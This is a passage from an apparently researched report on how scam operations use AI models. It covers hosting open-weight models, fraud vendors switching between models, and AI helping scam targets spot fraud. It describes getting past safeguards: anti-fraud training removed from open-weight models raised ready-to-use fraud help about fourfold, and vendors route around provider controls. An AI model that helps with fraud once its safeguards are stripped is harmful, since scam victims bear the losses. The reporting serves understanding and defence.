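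Squire also paid hosting companies to run the open-weight models instead of running them on her own machines. Using a host avoids the cost and speed problems that forum users described, but hosts can close accounts just as OpenAI can. There are many hosts, however, and a customer banned by one can move to another. An operation with its own computers and someone to maintain them doesn't need a host.

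The makers of open-weight models can still train them to guard against fraud before release, with differing results. Muse, an open-weight model from Meta, warned the buyer in 55 conversations, while GLM never did. But people can remove that training, and in the AI Security Institute's test, models with it removed gave ready-to-use help with fraud about four times as often as the models overall.

Fraud operations with software teams can most easily switch to another model, and vendors can do it for their customers. CloudSeven, the 007TG monitoring program, could already call DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama as well as Claude and Gemini. Compound bosses who fear Chinese surveillance could still use a Chinese model, because one running on the operation's own computer sends nothing back to its maker. Stricter controls at the big AI companies would therefore most hinder people working alone, who have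 no vendor or specialist to find them a replacement.

### Helping the person being scammed

An AI company can also help the target, whatever model the scammer uses. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and estimates that this happens up to three times more often than its use for scams. The ratio is probably too high, because the company can count only the scam use it recognizes. Even if both figures are right, they imply several hundred thousand uses for scams every month.

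This help reaches only people who have doubts and ask someone outside the conversation. One volunteer in the seven-day chat experiment became suspicious and asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed him.
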